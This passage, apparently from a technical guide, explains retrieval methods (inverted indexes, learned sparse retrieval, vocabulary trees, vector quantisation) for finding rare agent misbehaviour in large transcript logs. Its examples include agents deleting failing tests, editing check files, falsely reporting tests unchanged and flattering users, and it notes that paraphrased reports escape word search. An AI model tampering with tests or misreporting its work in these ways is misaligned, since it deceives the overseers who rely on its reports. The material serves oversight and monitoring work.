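A search engine that returns only the 10 best passages doesn't have to score every passage that contains a query word. While building the index, it can record the most that each word adds to any passage's score. During the search, it keeps the 10 best passages found so far, and a new passage must score higher than the lowest of them to be included.

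If the investigator asks for only one result, the threshold is 0.563 after the engine scores output 1. "Test" never contributes more than 0.231, so an output that contains "test" but not "deleted" cannot reach the threshold. The engine therefore skips output 2 without scoring it.

This can't lose a passage that scores above the threshold, because a passage's score is the sum of its words' contributions, and each contribution is between zero and that word's recorded maximum. If the maxima of the words that a passage could contain add up to no more than the threshold, its score can't exceed the threshold. The threshold never falls during the search, so the passage could not have entered the list later. At most, the engine drops a passage that ties with the last one kept. *Dynamic Superblock Pruning for Fast Learned Sparse Retrieval* (2025) uses the term "rank-safe" for any method that guarantees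 the k highest-scoring documents.

Elastic makes Elasticsearch, a search server built on Lucene. Its *MAXSCORE & block-max MAXSCORE* works through a larger example, a search for "the quick fox" in which the three words can add at most 0.2, 0.5 and 1 to a document's score. As the score threshold rises, each new candidate must meet stricter requirements.

| Threshold | What a new passage must contain |
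|---|---|
| up to 0.2 | any of the three words |
| above 0.2, up to 0.7 | "quick" or "fox" |
| above 0.7, up to 1.2 | "fox" |
| above 1.2, up to 1.5 | "quick" and "fox" |
| above 1.5, up to 1.7 | all three words |

Above 1.2, for instance, "fox" and "the" together are no longer enough. One unusual passage can make the method less effective by raising a word's maximum for the whole collection. Modern engines therefore split each posting list into blocks and store a maximum for each, so an outlier affects only its own block.

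*From MaxScore to Block-Max Wand* (Grand, Muir and colleagues, 2020) describes how Lucene adopted this technique. Because of saturation, no word can contribute more than its idf, so the developers had an upper limit even before they stored any maxima. On a standard collection of web pages, skipping cut the average time per query from 331 to 96 milliseconds for the 10 best results. For the best 1,000, it cut the time only from 521 to 370 milliseconds, because the thousandth-best score is a much lower threshold than the tenth-best. An investigator who asks for 10,000 candidates would probably see a smaller gain still.

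Elastic's *Magic WAND* explains that when an engine skips passages, the reported number of matches is only a lower bound unless the user asks for a full count. Finding out exactly how many passages contain a stock phrase therefore requires a slower search. Some systems also give up the guarantee of correct results to save time. *Approximate Cluster-Based Sparse Document Retrieval with Segmented Maximum Term Weights* (2024) describes methods that deliberately set the threshold too high, which can discard passages that belong in the results.

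### The index of 8.6 trillion tokens

Word indexes can cover far more text than the example log contains. In *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) used Elasticsearch to index 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens used to train Apertus, a family of open language models from Switzerland. The index covers training data, mostly web pages, and contains no model outputs, so it shows the resources needed to index at this scale and how word lists behave, but not how often models show a particular behaviour.

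The researchers worked on Alps, a Swiss supercomputer whose nodes each hold four Nvidia Grace Hopper modules. Indexing and searching took 7,741 node hours, including trial runs and tuning. They estimated that this used 4.3 megawatt-hours of electricity and less than 0.1% of the computation it took to train Apertus. The index of the English web pages took up 1.3 times as much space as the data, and the ratio was as high as 2.8 for some other languages.

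The system indexed English pages at about 10,300 per second. The researchers had expected a maximum of around 10,000, since each document needs two storage accesses whatever its length. At that rate, indexing the example log's 50 million passages would take less than an hour and a half. The main European collection managed only 589 documents per second. The researchers attribute the gap to the variety of languages, but they also removed duplicates in that run, and a smaller European collection indexed without this step reached 1,932 per second.

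Elasticsearch supports exact, fuzzy and Boolean (AND, OR and NOT) queries. For their safety searches, the researchers used phrase queries with a tolerance called slop. A slop of 0 requires the words to be adjacent, and a slop of 1 allows one other word between them, so "deleted the test" would match "deleted the failing test". Before indexing, the software removed web formatting, converted the text to lower case and replaced accented letters with plain ones.

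The team searched for the terms in a slur list and an obscenity list, and for 17 chemicals taken from a book on chemical weapons. In English, the slur list produced 1.25 billion hits, the obscenity list 662 million and the chemicals 3 million. Most of these hits are weak evidence of harm. "Dying" and "killing" were among the most frequent terms in several languages, and the leading chemicals included glycerine and nitric acid, which mostly appear in harmless contexts. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues note that Apertus does well on tests of toxic language despite having these words in its training data. The most useful finding is that rare names with a clear link to chemical weapons turned up in substantial numbers outside English, where an English-only filter would have missed them.

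Comparisons between languages are much weaker. The researchers conclude that less widely used languages contain less harmful content, but the obscenity list has 403 English terms and only 14 Filipino ones, and there is also less text in those languages. The French count of 202 million, against 15 million for German, also looks suspicious. The words "con", "péter" and "bitte" account for 190 million of the French hits, but "con" means "with" in Spanish and Italian, "bitte" means "please" in German, and "péter" without its accent is the name Peter. If the search covered the whole index, many of these hits probably have nothing to do with French obscenities.

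### What word search finds and what it misses

Word search works best on text whose wording is fixed by a program rather than written by a person or a model. Dubois and colleagues recommend matching fixed strings to find standard errors such as "command not found" and "permission denied". One of their example scanners searches only tool results for "command not found" and returns the name of each missing command. Using embeddings to find these errors would add computation and uncertainty without finding more of them.

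The same goes for commands, file names, web addresses and tool names. In the invented transcript from the previous section, a search for "checks.py" in the tool calls would find the edit at once. But the index has to preserve such strings, and software that splits text at punctuation may store "checks.py" as two words and drop the hyphen from a command's options. Elasticsearch can keep an exact copy of the text beside the simplified one, which is worth the extra space for tool calls.

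Stock phrases are less dependable. Dubois and colleagues suggest "You're absolutely right" as a sign of flattery and "test", "scenario" or "roleplay" as signs that a model suspects an evaluation. The flattery phrase is specific enough to search for, but "test" occurs throughout any coding log, so searching for it would return mostly ordinary work. Even a good phrase gives only a partial count, because models' phrasing changes between versions. A fall in the number of matches may mean that a new model flatters users less or that it flatters them in different words.

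The method misses paraphrases that share no words with the query. An agent that writes "removed the flaky check, suite is green now" may have done exactly what output 1 describes, but its message scores zero for the query "deleted test". So does a French report that the agent "a supprimé le contrôle". An investigator can add synonyms and translations joined by OR, which works well when there are few ways to describe or perform the action. But even simple actions have many variants. An agent can delete a file with a shell command or a line of Python, or overwrite it with nothing, and each leaves different words in the log.

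Some behaviour has no distinctive wording. For example, a false claim that the tests are unchanged uses the same words as a true one, so word search can only find candidates for a model to check later.

### Learned sparse retrieval

Learned sparse retrieval tries to fix the problem of paraphrase while keeping the inverted index. A neural encoder reads each passage and gives it a weight for every relevant word in a fixed vocabulary, including related words that the passage doesn't contain. All other words get zero, which is why the representation is called sparse. Queries get weights in the same way, and a passage's score is

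score(q, d) = Σ q_t · d_t,

where q_t and d_t are the weights of word t in the query and in the passage.

Suppose the encoder is given the passage "removed the flaky check, suite is green now" and assigns weights of 1.4 to "removed", 1.2 to "check", 0.9 to "deleted" and 0.8 to "test". The encoder added the last two words, which aren't in the passage. If the query "deleted test" has weights of 1.5 and 1.0, the passage scores 1.5 × 0.9 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 2.15, whereas BM25 gave it zero. The investigator can also read the weights to see why the passage matched.

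Nardini, Rizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Compact and Efficient Indexes for Learned Sparse Retrieval*, credit this expansion with reducing the mismatch between the words in queries and documents. Expansion only partly solves this problem for safety searches. The encoder adds words that tend to accompany the text, so "removed the duplicate check from the invoice form" may also gain "deleted" and "test", but it won't add "deception" to a false report that reads like a true one. An encoder trained on English may add nothing useful to French text, and its fixed vocabulary may break an unusual file name into fragments. An ordinary word index should stay in use for exact strings.

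Expansion also makes exact skipping harder. Expanded queries have tens of words instead of a few, and common words can carry large weights. The maxima therefore add up to a total that rarely falls below the threshold, so the engine can rule out few passages. Many fast indexes for these representations are approximate for this reason. One of them, Seismic, drops the low-weight entries from each posting list, groups the remaining passages into blocks by similarity and summarizes each block. A summary with the highest weight of every word in the block would be as safe as the maxima described above, but Seismic keeps only the largest of these weights to save memory, so it can skip a block that holds a top result. Nardini and colleagues report that Seismic answers a query in about 200 microseconds on MS MARCO, a standard collection of short web passages, with an index of about 7 GiB.

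Venturini (2026), who also co-wrote the paper by Nardini and colleagues, argues in *The abc index* that learned weights don't require an approximate index. His index divides the passages into fixed ranges, each small enough that its running scores fit in the processor's fastest memory, and applies block maxima within each range. It returns the exact results with the original weights and loses less than 1% of them when the weights are rounded to 8 bits.

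Which index is faster depends on how many results the user wants. For the best 10, approximate indexes set to find 99% of the true results were up to 4.3 times faster than the exact index. For the best 1,000, the exact index was the fastest on all four versions of MS MARCO that Venturini tested, and was 1.7 to 7.4 times faster than Seismic. It also took 13 to 32 seconds to build, compared with 9 to 27 hours for HNSW, an approximate index that links each passage to its neighbours. Venturini did not test searches for 10,000 results, but the trend suggests that the exact index would suit an investigator who wants that many candidates.

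## Turning vectors into words with a hierarchical vocabulary

An inverted index relies on passages sharing exactly the same words. Two embeddings are almost never identical, so a program has to group similar vectors before indexing them. If each group counts as a word, posting lists and the extra weight for rare words (inverse document frequency) work for vectors too.

### Visual words

The idea of turning vectors into words comes from computer vision. In *Video Google*, Sivic and Zisserman (2003) searched a film for every frame showing a given object, such as a poster. Their software picked out about 1,600 small regions in a typical frame and described each one by a vector of 128 numbers. They grouped some 200,000 of these vectors by k-means, a method that places k centres and moves them until each is the average of the vectors nearest to it. This gave about 16,000 centres, in separate lists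 for two kinds of region. They then replaced each vector with its nearest centre, or "visual word", a step called quantisation. Each frame became a list of visual words that an inverted index could store.

The researchers tested this on 164 frames showing 19 places in the film *Run Lola Run*. The ranking was perfect for 17 of the places, and they found no loss compared with matching the original vectors directly. The same words worked on *Groundhog Day*, a film that had not been used to build the vocabulary. One search of that film returned 73 frames, of which 53 showed the object, and the first wrong frame came 27th.

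Larger collections need more words. Nistér and Stewénius (2006), in *Scalable Recognition with a Vocabulary Tree*, point out that with 10,000 words and 1,000 regions per frame, a query has to go through about a tenth of the database. But a flat list of centres requires comparing each new vector with every centre, so a vocabulary 100 times larger takes 100 times as many comparisons. Nistér and Stewénius avoided this by clustering in stages.

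### Building the tree

The method has two settings, the number of branches k and the number of levels L.

1. Run k-means on a sample of vectors to get k centres, and divide the sample into k groups by nearest centre.
2. Run k-means again inside each group, using only that group's vectors.
3. Repeat until the tree has L levels. The kᴸ nodes on the last level are the leaves.
4. To file a new vector, compare it with the k centres at the top, go to the nearest, compare the vector with the k centres below that one, and continue down to a leaf. Add the vector's document to the leaf's posting list.

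A query vector goes down the tree in the same way, and the search reads the list at the leaf it reaches.

With k = 10 and L = 6, the tree has 1,000,000 leaves, and a vector reaches its leaf after 10 × 6 = 60 comparisons instead of 1,000,000. Filing the example log's 50 million passages takes 3 billion comparisons instead of 50 trillion. The tree has 1,111,110 centres across all its levels. If each is a 768-dimensional embedding with four bytes per number, they take up about 3.4 GB.

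| Level | Nodes | Average passages per node |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5,000,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 500,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 500 |
| 6 (leaves) | 1,000,000 | 50 |

Only the leaves need stored lists of passages, because a higher node's list combines the lists of the leaves below it. An investigator who finds too little in one leaf can therefore move up a level and read about ten times as many passages. New transcripts can go into the index as they arrive, without changing the tree.

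### Weights and scores

Nistér and Stewénius give each node i the weight

w_i = ln(N / N_i),

where N is the number of documents and N_i is the number with at least one vector that passed through the node. If transcripts are the documents, N is 10 million in the example log. A leaf that 50 transcripts reach has a weight of ln 200,000 = 12.2. A leaf full of routine reports that all tests passed, which 2 million transcripts reach, has a weight of ln 5 = 1.6.

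Suppose n_i of the query's vectors and m_i of a document's vectors pass through node i. Then q_i = n_i w_i, d_i = m_i w_i, and the score is

s(q, d) = ‖ q/‖q‖ − d/‖d‖ ‖.

The score is a distance, so lower is better. Dividing by the norms ‖q‖ and ‖d‖ keeps a document from scoring well just because it has many vectors. The L1 norm, which sums absolute values, gave the best results. With this norm, the score runs from 0, when query and document have the same nodes in the same proportions, to 2, when they share none.

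In an example that uses only leaves, an investigator queries with two passages from a confirmed tampering case. One is in A, a rare leaf with a weight of 12.2, and the other is in B, a common leaf with a weight of 1.6. Transcript X has one passage in A and four in C, another common leaf with a weight of 1.6. Transcript Y has one passage in B and four in C. The table shows each leaf's share after weighting and dividing by the norm.

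| | Leaf A | Leaf B | Leaf C | Score (computed before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 | |
| Transcript X | 0.65 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Transcript Y | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.77 |

X ranks first because it shares the rare leaf. Without the weights, both transcripts would score 1.6.

An inverted index can compute this score without reading whole transcripts. With the L1 norm, the formula reduces to 2 − 2 Σ min(q_i, d_i), where q_i and d_i are the values after division. A node missing from either the query or the transcript adds nothing to the sum, so the search only has to read the lists for the query's nodes.

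Dividing by the norm pushes long agent transcripts down the ranking, as the length term in BM25 does. A transcript with one passage in A and 2,499 in C scores 1.99, which is worse than Y, so it is safer to split a long transcript into short stretches, score each one, and keep the best score.

### Results on images

Nistér and Stewénius tested the tree on 6,376 photographs in groups of four, each group showing one object or place under different conditions. Each photograph served in turn as the query, and the goal was to rank the other three in its group first. They compared the tree with flat vocabularies on only about 1,400 of the photographs, because flat vocabularies were too slow for larger tests. These are some of the percentages of perfect retrieval.

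| Vocabulary | Norm | Perfect retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with 1,000,000 leaves | L1 | 90.6% |
| Tree with 1,000,000 leaves | L2 | 87.9% |
| Flat list of 10,000 words | L1 | 86.0% |
| Tree with 10,000 leaves | L1 | 81.3% |
| Flat list of 10,000 words (closest to Sivic and Zisserman) | L2 | 76.0% |

The gain comes from the size of the vocabulary. When both had 10,000 words, the tree did almost five points worse than the flat list, but the tree made a vocabulary of a million words practical.

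Weighting mattered much less with the large vocabulary. Removing the weights lowered the score from 90.6% to 90.2% with a million leaves, but from 76.0% to 70.1% with the flat list and the L2 norm. This is likely because most leaves in a very large vocabulary are rare anyway.

Nistér and Stewénius also tried stop lists, which drop the most or least frequent words from the index. Dropping the most frequent 2% lowered retrieval performance by less than a point, but dropping the least frequent 10% lowered it by about four points. Sivic and Zisserman had dropped both the top 5% and the bottom 10% of their words, partly to shrink the index. An investigator looking for rare behaviour should keep the rare words, since they may be the ones she needs.

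The largest test mixed the photographs with frames from seven films, for a total of one million images. A query took about a second on a machine with 8 GB of memory. Accuracy fell as the collection grew, because more images could be mistaken for the right ones.

### From image regions to passages

A photograph has a thousand or more local vectors, but a passage usually has one embedding, so a tree's errors do much more harm in text search. Suppose half of all vectors end up in a different leaf from their true match. Two pictures of the same building with 1,000 regions each would still have about 500 matching regions in the same leaves, but a text search that opens one leaf would miss half of the matching passages.

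When each passage has a single embedding, the tree also can't rank the 50 passages in a leaf, because they all share the same one word with the query. To rank them, the search has to compare the query with the passages' own vectors or with compressed copies of them.

One way to get more words per document is to treat the whole transcript as a document, with one word for each passage, and record the order of the words in the posting lists. The earlier three-part search for an agent that lies about leaving the tests alone then becomes a search for three nodes in order. Ordinary repair work produces the same sequence, so the investigator would get many matches and still need the judge. By comparison, if the three nodes were unrelated and each was a level-3 node with 50,000 passages from different transcripts, only about one transcript in the log would contain all three by chance.

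Another way is to index a vector for every token, using a ColBERT-type encoder. To score a passage, these encoders find the best match in it for each query token and add up the similarities, so a few relevant lines can affect the score even in a long passage. In the LIMIT test by Weller and colleagues, the multi-vector encoder did far better than those with one vector per text.

PLAID is a search engine for these encoders. It groups the token vectors around centroids (cluster centres). For each centroid, it keeps a list of the passages that have a token in that cluster. A search finds the centroids nearest to each query token and collects the passages on their lists. It then scores these passages roughly, using the centroids in place of the token vectors, and reconstructs more exact vectors only for the passages that score highest. The centroids form one flat list rather than a tree.

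Storing one word per token takes far more space than storing one per passage. The example log has 50 billion tokens, so each leaf of a million-leaf tree would hold 50,000 token vectors on average. At four bytes per entry, the posting lists would take up about 200 GB instead of 0.2 GB. Merging repeated words within a passage would save some of that space.

### A tree trained for search

K-means groups vectors only by how close together they are, which may not help retrieval. In *Hierarchical Retrieval at Scale*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2025) instead train a tree called ReTreever on pairs of queries and matching passages. An ordinary encoder, kept fixed during training, first embeds both texts. Each internal node of the tree has two branches and calculates the probability that a text goes left. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of reaching the leaf at its end.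 If a text goes left with probability 0.8 at the top node and 0.7 at the next, it reaches the leftmost node two levels below the top with probability 0.56.

A text therefore gets a probability for every leaf. The similarity between two texts with leaf probabilities a and b is

sim(a, b) = −½ Σ |a_l − b_l|,

which is 0 if the probabilities are identical and −1 if the texts have no leaf in common. Training adjusts the nodes so that matching pairs become similar and other pairs don't. Using probabilities makes this possible, because a firm choice between left and right would give the training procedure no gradual change to follow.

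The researchers used trees with ten levels and 1,024 leaves. On Natural Questions, a standard question-answering set, ReTreever scored 54.5 and a k-means tree of the same depth scored 14.9. The scale runs from 0 to 100 and gives more credit the nearer the right passage is to the top of the first ten results. On RepLiQA, another question-answering set, ReTreever scored 80.2 and the k-means tree 27.1. ReTreever took about 10 milliseconds per query and the k-means tree about 4.

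This comparison makes the k-means tree look worse than it is. Its search picked a single leaf and ranked only the passages there. ReTreever's 54.5 matches the score Gupta and colleagues report for comparing the query's leaf probabilities with those of every passage, so ReTreever seems to have ranked the whole collection. The training pairs also helped ReTreever. The encoder alone, without any training on the collection, scored 42.2 on Natural Questions. Adding a small trained network raised this to 52.2, and the best version of ReTreever reached 54.6. Most of the improvement over the plain encoder therefore doesn't require a tree.

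ReTreever's groups are easy to inspect. One branch narrows from science through medicine to HIV, and another from media to a single season of *Doctor Who*. But sorting by subject is a drawback for behaviour searches. The tree will group tampering in payment software with other payment software, and a rare behaviour has too few examples to train the tree to sort differently.

### Codes in place of clusters

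*UniDex* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a system built for video search at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, keeps the inverted index but replaces the cluster centres with codes that a neural network computes directly. The network produces three vectors for each query and eight for each video's text, so that different codes can stand for different meanings. It shrinks each vector to 19 numbers, maps each number into the range from 0 to 1, and rounds it to 0 or 1. The result is a 19-bit code, one of 2¹⁹ = 524,288 possible words. A video becomes a candidate if any of its eight codes is identical to any of the query's three, and a second network ranks the candidates.

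Rounding has the same weakness as a cell boundary, since 0.49 becomes 0 and 0.51 becomes 1. Training therefore includes a penalty for values near 0.5 and another for highly relevant videos whose codes differ from the query's. Removing the first penalty lowered recall by about 0.1 points, and removing the second lowered it by almost 3 points.

Li and colleagues tested UniDex on 10 million videos with 50,000 real search sessions. They measured what share of the videos recommended by Kuaishou's own search appeared in the first 300 results. UniDex found 70.7% of them, compared with 49.6% for BM25, 56.6% for the best learned sparse method and 55.3% for Kuaishou's existing inverted index. ColBERT, which compares vectors directly, found 71.0%. In a five-day live test, clicks rose by 0.185% and response times fell by 25%.

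They also varied the length of the codes, which shows how finer cells affect a search.

| Bits per code | Possible codes | Recall in the first 300 | Candidates per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 71.6% | 26,000 |
| 19 | 524,288 | 70.7% | 16,000 |
| 22 | 4.2 million | 68.8% | 10,000 |
| 24 | 16.8 million | 66.2% | 7,600 |

Longer codes give smaller cells, so fewer candidates reach the ranking stage and more of the correct ones are missed. With 19-bit codes, 0.16% of the collection reaches the ranking stage. In the example log, that would be 80,000 passages, which the ranking stage would have to cut to the 10,000 that the judge can read.

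These figures are hard to apply to safety searches. Li and colleagues trained on about 120 million search sessions and derived relevance labels partly from users' actions. No developer has millions of labelled examples of an agent cheating, and a network trained on ordinary queries would probably match text more by subject than by behaviour.

### Split neighbours, wrong branches and crowded cells

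A tree's errors are easiest to see with one-dimensional vectors. Suppose the two top centres lie at 0 and 10. The first has leaves at −4 and 4, and the second has leaves at 7 and 13.

Passages at 4.9 and 5.1 are close together, but the boundary between the top centres lies at 5. The first passage goes to the leaf at 4 and the second to the leaf at 7, so they share no word. Passages at 5.1 and 9.9 share a word, although they are 24 times as far apart. Philbin, Chum and colleagues (2008) note in *Lost in Quantization* that quantisation in effect treats the distance between two vectors as zero if they have the same word and infinite if they don't.

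The passage at 5.1 is also in the wrong leaf. It is 1.1 from the leaf at 4 and 1.9 from the leaf at 7, but it went right at the top split and can't go back. A flat list of the same four centres would have given it the word at 4, the same word as its neighbour at 4.9.

Each level of the tree adds boundaries that can separate similar passages. If two similar passages have a 95% chance of taking the same branch at each level, and the levels are independent, they reach the same leaf of a six-level tree 74% of the time. With a 90% chance per level, they do so 53% of the time.

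Searching with a vocabulary tree can be much less accurate than searching with a flat vocabulary. *Object retrieval with large vocabularies and fast spatial matching* (Philbin, Chum and colleagues, 2007) compared the two, using vocabularies of a million words to search 5,062 photographs of Oxford for 11 landmarks. Mean average precision was 0.439 with the tree and 0.618 with the flat vocabulary. The researchers suggest that bad splits near the root may be responsible, but add that the tree's performance needs more work to understand. The gap was much smaller on the photographs that Nistér and Stewénius had used, where the tree placed an average of 3.29 of the four right images in its first four results and the flat vocabulary placed 3.45.

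Philbin and colleagues built eight randomised trees over the centres of a flat vocabulary of that size and used them only to search for the centre nearest each vector. This made the vocabulary practical because they didn't have to compare each vector with every centre. A shared queue held the most promising unexplored branches of all eight trees, and the search stopped after a fixed number of paths. For moderate vocabulary sizes, it assigned less than 1% of vectors to a different centre than an exact comparison would have. The amount of computation grows with vocabulary size at the same rate as in a vocabulary tree, so using a million words no longer requires a vocabulary tree.

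A third kind of error particularly affects rare behaviour. K-means puts its centres where there are many vectors, because that reduces the total error most. If the tree is built from a 1% sample of the example log, the sample will contain on average one of the 100 relevant passages, which is far too few for them to get a leaf of their own. The relevant passages will end up in the nearest large cell, perhaps one with 200,000 passages of routine test editing. If each of those 200,000 comes from a different transcript, the leaf has a weight of only ln 50 = 3.9, instead of the 12.2 that a rare leaf would get.

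Nistér and Stewénius leave posting lists above a certain length out of the scoring, because common words do little to distinguish items and their lists take a long time to read. This sometimes improves image search results. In a safety search, however, it can exclude all examples of a behaviour if they are assigned to common words, so it is better to keep long lists and rank the passages in them by their own vectors.

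Choosing the training sample more carefully may also help. Schindler and colleagues (2007), in *City-Scale Location Recognition*, tried to identify where in a city a photograph was taken. Building their vocabulary from the most informative features let them search ten times as many images. An investigator could similarly add confirmed cases, and harmless passages that resemble them, to the sample used to build the tree. This can only help with behaviour she already has examples of.

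### Soft assignment

Soft assignment files a vector under several nearby words instead of one. Philbin and colleagues, in their 2008 paper, give each word a weight proportional to

exp(−d² / 2σ²),

where d is the distance from the vector to the word's centre and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. They keep the r nearest words and scale their weights to add up to 1. With σ = 0.5 and centres at distances 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5, the weights are 67%, 28% and 5%. Two neighbours on opposite sides of a boundary then usually have some words in common.

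The researchers tested this on the Oxford photographs with r = 3, then repeated the test with vocabularies built from photographs of Paris. The table shows mean average precision for vocabularies of a million words.

| Method | Vocabulary from Oxford | Vocabulary from Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, one word per vector | 0.422 | 0.401 |
| Flat, one word per vector | 0.614 | 0.403 |
| Flat, three words per vector | 0.673 | 0.494 |

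With the Paris vocabulary, the flat list lost nearly all of its advantage over the tree. Much of its lead in the Oxford test may therefore have come from building the vocabulary from the same photographs it had to search. Developers who build a vocabulary from one model's transcripts and use it on the next model's are closer to the Paris case. Soft assignment helped more with the Paris vocabulary, raising the score by 0.09, compared with 0.06 with the Oxford one.

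The gains shrank when the researchers added about 100,000 unrelated photographs. With the Oxford vocabulary, the score then rose from 0.498 to 0.534. Using more than four words per vector brought no further benefit.

The index also grew from 36 MB to 108 MB. For the example log, filing each passage under three leaves would increase the posting lists from about 200 MB to 600 MB, plus some space for the weights. Each leaf would hold 150 passages on average, so a search would have three times as many to check.

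The leaves nearest to a vector may be in different branches of the tree, so finding them takes more than following a single path down. Giving credit for a shared parent node instead takes less computation, but it lowered the tree's score from 0.422 to 0.410 in the Oxford test. The ten leaves under one parent are often not the ten nearest to the vector, and this method ignores their distances from it. *Efficient and Compact Visual Feature Descriptors Hashing Using Hierarchical Multiple Assignment K-Means* (Ercoli, Bertini and Del Bimbo, 2018) builds assignment to several clusters into hierarchical k-means itself.

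### Following several branches

A search can also follow several branches on the way down the tree. In *City-Scale Location Recognition*, Schindler and colleagues generalise the tree search this way, which effectively gives a finished tree more branches per node. They report better results with it on a collection of 30,000 street images.

The simplest version keeps only the b nearest nodes at each level. In the one-number example, keeping both top nodes is enough to reach the leaf at 4. With b = 3 in the six-level tree, a vector needs 10 + 5 × 30 = 160 comparisons instead of 60. Filing all 50 million passages this way takes 8 billion comparisons instead of 3 billion, still far fewer than the 50 trillion a flat list would need without a shortcut.

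At query time, an investigator can keep far more nodes at each level, because she has only one vector to send down the tree. Suppose she keeps the nearest 200. The search makes 10 comparisons on the first level, 100 on the second, 1,000 on the third and 2,000 on each of the last three, or 7,110 in total. It ends with 200 leaves, which together hold 10,000 passages on average. That is the most the judge can read if each passage comes from a different transcript. Even if she opened 1,000 leaves and ranked the 50,000 passages in them by each passage's own vector, she would compare the query with only 0.1% of the log.

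It is uncertain whether reading 0.1% of the log is enough. Gupta and colleagues restricted the share of a collection that a search could read. On all four text collections, every method they tried, including ReTreever and two standard indexes based on clusters, got significantly worse below 30%. For the example log, 30% would be 15 million passages. Their trees had only 1,024 leaves, and each question had a particular passage as its answer, so the figure may be too pessimistic for a larger tree and an investigator who can accept many false candidates. But it is a reason to test different numbers of open leaves on the log itself before relying on a search that reads a tiny part of it.

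## Compressing vectors and measuring what the index misses

A search needs vectors to rank the passages in the cells it opens. An embedding of 1,024 four-byte numbers occupies 4,096 bytes, so the vectors for the example log's 50 million passages take up 205 GB. Many large indexes therefore keep only a short code for each vector in memory and estimate distances from the codes. Errors in these estimates add to the losses at cell boundaries, so anyone who relies on such an index has to measure how much it misses.

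### Product quantisation

The simplest code for a vector is the number of its nearest centre, as in a vocabulary tree. However, all passages with the same centre get the same estimated distance, and telling 50 million passages apart would take an impractically long list of centres. Product quantisation builds a very long list of centres by combining many short ones.

1. Cut every embedding into pieces of equal length. An embedding of 1,024 numbers gives 64 pieces of 16 numbers.
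2. Run k-means on the first pieces of a sample of embeddings, then on the second pieces, and so on, to get 256 centres for each position.
3. Replace each piece with the number of its nearest centre. A number from 0 to 255 fits in one byte, so each passage takes up 64 bytes.

The program stores 64 × 256 centres, about 1 MB in total, but they combine into 256⁶⁴ possible vectors. The codes for the whole log take 3.2 GB.

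If q_j is the j-th piece of the query and c_j(x) is the centre that replaces the j-th piece of passage x, the estimated squared distance is

d(q, x)² ≈ Σ ‖q_j − c_j(x)‖².

The program first computes the squared distance from each piece of the query to all 256 centres for that position and keeps the 16,384 results in a table. For each passage, it then looks up 64 of these results and adds them.

In a small example, each embedding has four numbers and is cut into two pieces, and each piece has two centres. The query is (0.8, 0.4, 0.7, 0.6).

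| Piece | Centre | Squared distance from the query's piece |
|---|---|---|
| First | A = (1, 0) | 0.20 |
| First | B = (0, 1) | 1.00 |
| Second | C = (1, 1) | 0.25 |
| Second | D = (0, 0) | 0.85 |

A passage at (0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9) is nearest to A and C, so its code is AC and its estimated squared distance is 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45. The true value is 0.15. The next table adds two more passages.

| Passage | Embedding | Code | True squared distance | Estimate |
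|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9) | AC | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 2 | (1.1, −0.2, 1.2, 1.3) | AC | 1.19 | 0.45 |
| 3 | (0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | BC | 0.21 | 1.25 |

Passages 1 and 2 have the same code, so they get the same estimate. Passage 3 is the second nearest but is ranked last by the estimates. Longer codes reduce both problems but don't eliminate them.

Grave, Cisse and Joulin (2017), in *Unbounded cache model for online language modeling with open vocabulary*, applied this method to text. They stored millions of a language model's internal states so that the model could look up similar contexts. They divided the vectors into 4,096 cells and searched the 8 cells nearest to each query. They compressed the difference between each vector and its cell's centre instead of the vector itself. These differences are usually smaller than the vectors, so the same number of centres can represent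 them more precisely.

Product quantisation does not guarantee a limit on the size of its errors. *RaBitQ*, the paper that introduced a competing method, reports that product quantisation fails badly on some real datasets. Searches may be especially likely to miss rare behaviour, as they are with a vocabulary tree, because unusual passages may lie far from every centre.

### Residual quantisation

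Residual quantisation also combines short lists of centres, but each list describes the whole vector. The program runs k-means on the embeddings, finds the centre nearest to each one and subtracts it. It then runs k-means on the remainders from all passages together, subtracts again, and repeats this a fixed number of times. Starting from r₀ = x, step l picks the centre v_l nearest to r_{l−1} and leaves

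r_l = r_{l−1} − v_l.

The sum of the chosen centres approximates the original vector. For example, if the nearest centre to (0.9, 0.2) is (1, 0), the remainder is (−0.1, 0.2). If the nearest centre to that remainder in the second list is (−0.1, 0.1), the new remainder is (0, 0.1), and the squared error falls from 0.05 to 0.01.

Residual quantisation resembles a vocabulary tree, but it stores one list of centres per level instead of one per node. *Model-enhanced Vector Index* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses four levels with 32 centres each, so 128 stored centres define 32⁴ = 1,048,576 clusters. A tree with 32 branches per node and four levels has the same number of leaves but stores about 1.08 million centres. The extra centres let the tree fit its lower levels to each branch, which residual quantisation cannot do because all branches share the same list at each level.

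In *A Systematic Study of Semantic ID Spaces for Generative Information Retrieval*, Allal, Randrianarivo and Lamprier (2026) treat product quantisation and residual quantisation as extremes of one method. Their program cuts a vector into C pieces and applies L residual steps to each, which gives a code with C × L parts. Setting L = 1 gives product quantisation, and setting C = 1 gives residual quantisation. They wanted codes that a language model could generate as document names, so most of their results don't apply to distance estimates, but their counts of shared codes do.

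When 319,927 documents were given four-part codes, residual k-means produced only 53% as many different codes as there were documents. A version that trained all the lists together produced 95%, close to the 98% maximum possible given the duplicate texts. Allal and colleagues attribute the difference to k-means assigning too many documents to a few centres. A 64-part code has far more possible values, so documents that share a code in the example log should mostly be near-copies.

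### RaBitQ

RaBitQ's errors have a provable limit because the method doesn't learn its centres from the data. *Practical and Asymptotically Optimal Quantization of High-Dimensional Vectors in Euclidean Space* (Gao, Gou and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and extends it to longer codes. The basic version has three steps.

1. Subtract the centre c of the passage's cell from its vector x and divide the result by its length. This gives a vector o of length 1. Do the same to the query vector y to get q.
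2. Rotate all these vectors by the same random rotation.
3. For each number in the rotated passage vector, store one bit that records whether it is positive or negative.

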